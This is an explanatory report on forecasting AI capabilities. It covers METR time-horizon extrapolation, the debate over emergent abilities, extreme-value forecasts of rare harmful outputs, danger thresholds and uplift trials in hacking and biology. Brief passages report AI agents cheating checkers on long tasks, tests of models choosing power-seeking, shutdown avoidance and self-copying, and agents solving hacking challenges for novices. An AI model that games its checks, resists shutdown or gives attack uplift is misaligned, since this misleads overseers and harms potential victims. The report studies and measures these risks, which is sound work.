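Longer tasks are expensive to make. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of work to take part. Cheating is another problem. Metavert cites METR's finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs that the checking program passed were not legitimate successes.

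METR published an updated version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI in one exercise, its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend may therefore describe progress on work that a program can check much better than it describes progress in research judgment, which automated AI research would also need.

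### Extending the line to a month of work

A forecaster who wants to know when a model will have an even chance of completing a one-month task can start from Claude Mythos Preview, which has an even chance at 16-hour tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year.

1. 167 divided by 16 is 10.4, which is 3.4 doublings.
2. At 131 days per doubling, this takes 443 days, or about 15 months.
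3. At 196 days per doubling, it takes 663 days, or about 22 months.

From April 2026, the faster rate gives mid-2027 and the slower rate gives early 2028. The same calculation starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, at the rate METR reported then, would have given mid-2029.

The next table repeats the calculation with both ends of Mythos Preview's interval, and adds the rate since 2024.

| Starting time horizon | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
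|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 13 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 16 hours | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 55 hours | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |

At the 131-day rate, uncertainty about the starting point alone moves the date by almost a year, more than the difference between the 131-day and 196-day forecasts that start from 16 hours. A forecaster can reduce this error by starting from the fitted line, which averages over many models, instead of the latest model. But if the latest models really have risen above the line, this gives a date that is too late.

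The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of these forecasts, gives Mythos Preview a time horizon of four hours at 80% success. Reaching 167 hours from there would take 5.4 doublings, or 23 months at the faster doubling rate and 35 at the slower. Forecasters have to decide separately which success rate would signal real danger before they can give a date.

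### Errors in the human times

The human times can also be wrong. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's group of timed workers "exceedingly small" and biased, and its tasks contrived. METR concedes that its workers come to each task without the background an employee would have, so they probably take longer than an expert would on the job. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. It also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on a program to score it.

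If every human time is too long by the same factor, correcting them moves all the points on the chart down together and doesn't change the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in November 2026, including uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons changed more. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

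A forecast date depends on the height of the trend line as well as its slope, so a stable doubling time is only partly reassuring. Shifting the line's height by a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to 1.2 doublings, which moves the forecast date for one-month tasks by five months at the faster doubling rate and nearly eight at the slower. ErnestScribbler also names an error that could change the slope and can't be detected from the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower.

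### Is the growth really exponential?

The calculation so far assumes exponential growth. Faster-than-exponential growth would bring the one-month date forward, and S-shaped growth might mean that it never comes.

In March 2025, METR compared an exponential fit with a linear one and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The exponential fitted much better. METR rejected the S-curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so when a forecaster has only that part, tiny changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

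Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve using the 15 models that had led the field up to November 2025. METR had said that such a fit would put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, far in the future, but this one put it on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. An error of 20 minutes on GPT-5 counts for more than any possible error on GPT-2, whose time horizon is a few seconds. METR fits its line so that equal percentage errors count equally. The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it only on the data they had fitted it to. They present the S-curve as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecast is,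 not as a forecast of their own.

Later results nevertheless count against the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which for this curve was in June 2025. METR's original estimates were about 1.6 hours for o3 in April and 2.3 hours for GPT-5 in August, so the curve must have passed through roughly 1.9 hours in June, which puts its ceiling a little under four hours. Three months after the last model in the data, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the lower end of that interval was five hours.

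Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats a model's time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning ability that developers add in post-training. As the first levels off, the second drives growth, so the product can look exponential for years. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. If this model is right, the exponential continues only if a new technique arrives each time the gains from an old one level off, and the historical data would look much the same whether or not that happens.

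The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that METR's estimated doubling time falls from 196 days to 131 and then 89 as METR excludes earlier models. In a true exponential, the doubling time would be the same whichever year the analysis started from. The drop could reflect continuous acceleration or a single change to a steeper line in 2023 or 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. These two explanations imply very different forecast dates.

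Anthropic's internal results support continuing acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on the company's capability index, the AECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the increase. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling that took 131 days would take about 69, and the one-month date would be about eight months from the start instead of 15. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI) points out that, without the unreleased models, the record could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders therefore depend on companies to show their unreleased models if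 they want to check whether progress is accelerating.

A more basic difficulty is that the shape of the curve depends on the unit. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it does over most of the range, but that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Their curves also predicted the results of held-out tasks better than the best version METR had tried, published in Alexander Barry's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions.

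Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in the existing data. When they plotted their estimates of the models' abilities directly and rescaled them, the points almost coincided with METR's time horizons. They suggest that METR's method may in effect measure general ability at software tasks and then express it in hours. That is a problem for extrapolation because nobody knows how hard tasks of 100 or 200 hours are for AI compared with tasks of ten. If difficulty hardly rises with length in that range, time horizons will shoot up even if ability improves no faster than before, and if it rises steeply, they will appear to stall.

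### Converting an index score into hours

Because METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, some forecasters began to estimate time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is available for more models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes the usual rule of thumb, that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If one model has an 80% horizon of four hours, a model that scores ten points higher should have an 80% horizon of 16 hours.

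The rule agrees well with METR's trend. It converts Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. METR's figure for models since 2023 is 131 days. The rule comes from models that METR had measured, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, a doubling would take ten months.

Small errors in the rule grow quickly with distance. For a model 20 points above the one with the four-hour horizon, the rule gives a horizon of 64 hours. The horizon would be 128 hours if each doubling actually takes four points, and 40 hours if it takes six. The ECI also combines many skills, while METR's tasks are mostly about software. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's AECI to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.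 The longest tasks on which METR had tested earlier models took about 30 hours.

Records from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the converted horizons with results on real research tasks, where AI succeeded 80% of the time when tasks took about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's task times come from workers who are new to each project, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The messiness of real work explains part of the rest.

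Growth inside the companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A line through the log-odds of the two groups in each month gives a rough 50% time horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, which is between METR's two main rates. But the same lines put the 80% time horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The agents improved much more on long tasks than the lines imply they did on short ones, so by October their success rate fell less steeply as tasks got longer. On METR's tasks the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, and a forecaster who assumed the same of OpenAI's research would have expected the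 80% time horizon to more than double in those seven months.

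## Do abilities appear gradually or suddenly as models grow?

A forecaster can extend a curve only once it has begun to rise. If hacking skill improves a little with each increase in model size, developers can use small models' scores to predict how well larger ones will hack. If the skill is absent up to some size and then appears almost complete, the smaller models all score zero, and developers can't use those scores to predict when it will appear. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which of these happens.

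### Abilities that smaller models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as training compute rose, sometimes by several factors of ten, and then climbed well above it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP or less did no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP did much better.

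Even the largest version of GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Scores had stayed flat as the model grew, which misled its developers into suggesting that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design but was trained with about eight times as much compute, later passed the test.

Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning helped only above about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and fine-tuning models to follow instructions made small ones worse. A developer who tried either technique only on small models would have concluded that it was useless. Wei and colleagues also stressed that better training data can make abilities emerge at a smaller scale.

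How sudden a jump looks depends partly on the scale of the graph. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark on which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. On a log-odds scale, a line through the first two scores predicts 99% for the largest model, so its real score was lower than the extrapolation, even though the raw percentages seem to leap at the end. The prediction depends on measuring the 1% accurately, and on a test of 100 questions that score is a single correct answer.

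### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and it scores a point only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, it succeeds with probability p<sup>L</sup>. For a ten-step task this gives:

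| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task | Chance that a 100-task test shows no success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 11% | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | almost 0 |

The first column rises evenly, but the second stays flat and then rises sharply. A forecaster who has scores of 3% and 11% can predict the next model's score fairly well, since a line through their log-odds gives 33% and the true score is 35%. A forecaster whose models are still in the top two rows probably has nothing to fit. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it predicted GPT-4's coding results, and it left out the problems that small models never solved.

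Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly rather than suddenly. Even the smallest model did better than chance under all-or-nothing marking once they used many more questions. They then looked at the jumps that earlier researchers had reported in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% appeared under two marking rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give full marks or none. They also created jumps on purpose in image models by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only if its error fell below a cut-off.

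The 2023 paper concludes only that some reported jumps were artefacts, a narrower claim than its title suggests, and explicitly allows that others may be real. The independence assumption is false, as the paper acknowledges, but the predicted curves resemble the published ones.

Danger can rise sharply even when the underlying skills improve smoothly. Someone who gets only nine of the ten steps in making a pathogen right does not have a pathogen. If harm requires every step, all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure it. A model whose success rate on each step rises from 0.8 to 0.9 becomes about three times as likely to complete all ten, assuming the steps are independent. Tracking success on each step can still help forecasters see the change coming.

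### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues, is the most direct reply. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose gradually. Model size affected scores only through the loss.

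Du and colleagues then repeated the analysis of the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option had the same turning point. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities and is better when lower, did improve earlier, but they argued that this was not real progress. On a four-option question, a model that always answers A with certainty gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model knows anything about the questions, so a smooth improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 can consist entirely of learning to guess evenly.

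This is strong evidence about multiple-choice exams but weaker evidence about the word problems. Those have several steps, and Du and colleagues did not rescore them with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing marking could still explain that part of the result. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokenization, so it isn't comparable with the losses OpenAI has published for its own code.

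*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the metric does not remove this threshold. But the task is artificial, and it shows only that real jumps in ability are possible.

An ability can also appear suddenly during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied copies of the open Pythia models saved throughout training, covering five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten separately trained models of each size. One task was to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.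 The task takes a single prediction, so the jump did not come from multiplying probabilities over several steps.

The leap coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use for the next prediction. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the leap, that version gained most of the ability. Larger models learned the skill sooner on average. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason, describes similar abrupt transitions in models trained from scratch on symbolic reasoning puzzles.

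These are tiny skills in tiny models. A hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues, which Schaeffer and colleagues discuss in the 2023 paper, could reconcile them with smooth overall progress. It proposes that models learn many separate small skills, and that larger models learn more of them. An average over thousands of skills would then rise smoothly, while a task that needs a particular combination would become possible only when a model learned the last skill required. Hacking into a well-defended system may be such a task.

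Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models of the same size, trained on addition in the same way from different random starting points, fell into two groups when given longer numbers than they had seen. One group could add them and the other mostly couldn't. The scaling curve could look smooth or sudden depending on the choice of starting points. Someone who trains only one model of each size could therefore miss a dangerous skill. If a fifth of small models would learn it, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and five runs all miss it 33% of the time. The share of runs that succeed rises with size, so it might be a better quantity to extrapolate than the score of any one model.

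### Why a predictable loss can give an unpredictable score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed individual questions from loss to final score. They measured how closely the result on each question tracked training compute, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

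On a set of school science questions, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, among all possible next tokens, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when only the answer options were considered and their probabilities were rescaled to add up to one. It fell further when the probabilities were converted into right or wrong.

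Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. A forecaster must therefore predict how the probability of each wrong option will change with scale. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones varied by many factors of ten, and these fluctuations don't cancel when researchers average over many questions.

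The Brier score, which the 2023 paper offered as a remedy, didn't make performance predictable here. So performance can be hard to forecast even when a continuous measure removes an apparent jump. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

Lourie and colleagues add that small models can mislead because they are very sensitive to their training settings, such as how quickly the parameters change. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the researchers couldn't see a scaling law at all in models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 256 combinations they found an accurate one, which they checked on a model of 268 million. If a laboratory sees no trend in a few badly tuned small models, that is therefore weak evidence that no trend exists. Even with 256 combinations, small errors grew when the researchers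 extrapolated the loss, and they recommend using small models mainly to learn which designs scale well.

### Curves that change slope

Another group of researchers accepts that curves bend and tries to build the bends into the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws end to end. With one bend, their formula is

y = a + b·x<sup>−c<sub>0</sub></sup> · (1 + (x/d)<sup>1/f</sup>)<sup>−c<sub>1</sub>f</sup>

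Here y is the error or score, x is compute or another measure of scale, and a is the limit that y approaches. On logarithmic axes, the curve follows one nearly straight line until about x = d and then another, whose slope differs by c<sub>1</sub>. The constant f sets how gentle the bend is. If the models start out no better than guessing, c<sub>0</sub> is zero and the first line is flat.

Caballero and colleagues hid the results of the largest models and predicted them from the smaller ones. Their formula gave the best prediction on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the best of four older formulas. Researchers still use formulas of this family. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, for example, fits the loss with the sum of two power laws.

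In most of these tests, however, some of the models used for the fit were already near the bend. This matters because, under the formula, a sharp bend has almost no effect on much smaller models. When x is a tenth of d, a gentle bend (f = 1, c<sub>1</sub> = 1) has already pulled the curve 9% away from the first line, which a careful experiment could detect. With a sharp bend (f = 0.2), the difference is about two parts in a million, which no experiment on small models could detect, so a forecaster would keep extending the first line. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most published fits also give only a single best estimate, so a reader can't tell how much they allow for a possible bend.

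Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for advance signs inside the model instead. Across 80 training runs of small models, an internal precursor appeared about 84% of the way to the point in training where the ability itself appeared. Multiplying the precursor's arrival time by 1.19 therefore forecast when the ability would appear, and this rule held in all five runs of a blind test on a new configuration. If the precursor appeared on day 84 of a run, the developer would have about 16 days' notice. The method works only for abilities that researchers can name beforehand and whose internal precursors they already know. Nobody can yet say that hacking or weapons design meets both conditions.

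### Reasoning models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from models that were trained to predict text and then tested on short questions, and much less comes from models trained by reinforcement learning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that large-scale reinforcement learning, together with search while answering, moved models from following procedures to planning strategies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether abilities emerge suddenly, and cites the papers from 2022 and 2023.

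Small changes in reliability per step should matter most for agents, which may take thousands of steps on one job. An agent that makes a fatal error once in 1,000 steps completes a 5,000-step job 0.7% of the time. Halving its error rate raises that to 8% and doubles the length of job it can finish half the time. If error rates kept halving at regular intervals, the result would be the kind of exponential growth in time horizons that METR has measured.

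METR's data don't fit the simple version, though, in which every step carries the same independent risk of failure. In that case, the 50% time horizon would be about three times the 80% one, but for the best public models in early 2026 it was eight times as long. An agent's repeated runs at one task also usually all succeed or all fail. Together, these results look more like the combination of skills in Michaud's hypothesis than like a uniform error rate.

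### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A similar problem arises when a developer releases a model. The model may refuse all of a thousand harmful test requests and then receive billions from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, measures each request's *elicitation probability* p instead of recording whether the request worked. This is the chance that the model gives the harmful response to that request, and it is a smooth quantity even when every test ends in a refusal.

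Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the size of the sample. Under fairly general conditions, the forecast takes the form

−log(−log p<sub>n</sub>) = u + v·log n

where p<sub>n</sub> is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

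Suppose, using invented numbers, that one test request in 100 has p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has p above one in 10,000. Then −log p fell from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, as n rose tenfold. If it keeps falling by that factor, it will be 6.1 at 10,000 requests and 4.1 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst of the 1,000 in the test. Someone who found that request and sent it 100 times would probably get an answer.

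Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and versions of them without safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

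In another experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model, giving it different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one.

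These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, but real use can involve a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of request as the testers, but attackers adapt. Because the fit uses only ten points, a different sample of test requests can change the result considerably. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics to the chance that at least one request will exceed a chosen danger level. If one request in 100,000 exceeds that level, the chance is 63% over 100,000 requests. Both methods describe a model that already exists. To predict the next model's behavior, a developer would have to measure elicitation probabilities in a series of models and see whether they follow a trend.

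### What each view implies for early warning

If all-or-nothing marking causes the jumps, developers can get a warning by recording partial progress. In the ten-step example, a developer who tracked the steps would have seen 50%, 60% and 70% while the test showed roughly 0%, 0% and 3%. But someone has to break the dangerous task into steps and test them while the models still fail at the whole. Outsiders usually can't do this. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues could not examine three of the model families with reported jumps because neither the models nor enough of their answers were public.

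If an ability begins at a certain loss, scores stay flat above that loss, and the first developer to reach it will have no warning from smaller models. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores climbed gradually after the turning point, so a developer that saves copies of its model often during training and tests each one could notice the climb before it reached a dangerous level. If the timing of the turning point is random, the developer also needs several small training runs instead of the usual one.

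In the original 2022 study, Wei and colleagues measured models' loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks where scores had jumped suddenly. The loss had been improving even in the small models, whose scores were still at chance. But the researchers measured it only after they knew about the jumps, and even then they could not predict the scale at which scores would jump.

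## At what score does a model become dangerous?

Extending a scaling curve can predict a model's future score, but not which score is dangerous. A developer that expects its next model to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks still has to decide whether 60% is a reason to stop. People answer that question by working back from an imagined attack, asking experts, comparing models with skilled workers, and running trials in which novices attempt a task with and without AI.

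### Working back from the harm

Karnofsky chose the six dangerous abilities described earlier by *threat modelling*, which means working out who might misuse an ability, how they would do it and how much damage would follow. He talked to AI companies, government testing institutes and subject specialists, then roughly estimated the damage with and without strict safeguards. For a sense of scale, he used past disasters, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars, and the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost about $10 billion. He finds the case for a hacking threshold weaker than the case for a biological one.

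Ideally, the safeguards that a threshold triggers should prevent more harm than they cause, including the harm of delaying useful products. At the end of 2024, whether they would do so was still a matter of judgement, because the threat models behind most of the six abilities were exploratory. The people making that judgement also have interests of their own. Karnofsky, for example, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

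To connect a threat to a score, Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one example, a model guides an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but no harder test could be run to check, so the developer should assume the model is dangerous.

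Limit evals are slow and expensive, so testers mostly use cheaper tests of skills that the full task would require. A model that fails the cheaper test would presumably fail the full task too, but testers learn much less from a pass. A developer can therefore stop feeling reassured at a score far below the one at which the model becomes dangerous.

Irregular, a security company, tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and reports in *Model Evaluation* that it did well on single hacking tasks but completed none of the longer attack scenarios. Irregular notes that OpenAI's "High" rating for cyber risk can be based on "canary" thresholds, which are cautious early-warning levels. A forecast of when a model will be rated High therefore predicts when its developer will lose confidence in its safety, which may be well before the model can carry out a whole attack.

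### Comparing models with people

A raw score is easier to interpret when tasks are graded by the human skill they require. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about 50% by the time of the report. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. DIGIT, a news site, describes that task as requiring up to ten years of experience.

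These levels describe isolated skills, but harm also depends on how many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups attempt a certain attack each year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected damage is $500 million a year. A model that doubles the success rate doubles that figure, while a model that keeps the success rate the same but makes the attack easy enough for 2,000 groups to try raises it tenfold.

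*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds estimates of this kind from incident data and expert review. It first estimates the risk when attackers get no real help from AI, then adds the effect of models that can solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The baseline assumes that AI could not solve even the easiest benchmark task, and the paper supports this by noting that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of one hacking benchmark in May 2024. But GPT-4o did solve some tasks, so the baseline may already include some help from AI, in which case the estimated increase in risk would be too small.

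### Trials with novices

A trial can measure directly how much a model helps people who lack the skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges and let half of them use leading 2025 chatbots. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

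This is weak evidence that the chatbots didn't help. With about 78 people in each group, and about half of them succeeding, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more. Among the novices alone, the difference would have to be even larger.

The result also went out of date quickly. Four weeks after RAND published the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that AI agents available in April 2026 had solved all the same challenges. The agents took under an hour on each and cost less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The human participants had been given up to eight hours. The trial had measured how well a chatbot could help a novice carry out an attack, but a few months later AI agents could do so with little human involvement.

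In 2025 Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted hands-on laboratory biology tasks, and those with AI did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Some people concluded that the need for practical know-how, which nobody can learn from text, protects society from amateur weapon-makers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records. For one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned the work correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%. Many of the failures came from wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give.

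Other evidence is mixed. DIGIT reports that AISI found models were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. Anthropic found no benefit in a 2024 experiment on basic laboratory procedures, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and those who used Claude 4 models with the safeguards off scored higher and made fewer serious errors. Obtaining a weapon also takes materials, practical skill and persistence, but the results still led Anthropic to add safeguards.

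Experts disagree about how much protection is left. According to a *New York Times* analysis summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited and is more concerned about models trained directly on biological data. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on lab inexperience as a defence. No published curve for biological risk is comparable to the ones for hacking, and trials happen only about once a year, each with different models and tasks, so there is little data to fit a curve to.

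### Curves for hacking ability

Several groups have applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, describes the first of these studies, from June 2025. It used five existing benchmarks and found that the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a person six minutes. Peters lists its weaknesses, which are that each model had one attempt per task, many of the human times were estimates made with the help of AI, and all the long tasks came from hacking competitions, whose tasks resemble puzzles more than real attacks.

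A later study by Lyptus Research, a safety research company, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. As The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports, the best models of early 2026 reached about three hours. AISI uses its own set of tasks and the stricter 80% success rate, which it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

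| Study | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months, since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months, since 2024 |

The two studies find fairly close doubling times but very different time horizons. If Peters' six-minute horizon had doubled every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus measured in models released that month. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks and the set-up. Someone who sets a threshold at "one hour of hacking work" would therefore get very different dates from the two studies.

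AISI has little data on the long tasks that matter most. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and experts have timed just over a third of the whole set. Its estimated doubling time doesn't depend much on any one model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when one is left out. But the newest models soon improved faster than the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at AISI's faster rate, which gives August 2027, but Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed all six of the long tasks on every attempt.

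AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend. It says its fitted curve is not a prediction or a law, and that the data can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Peters also thinks such charts are meant to help policymakers understand the pace of change, and that they can't be used to judge risk definitively.

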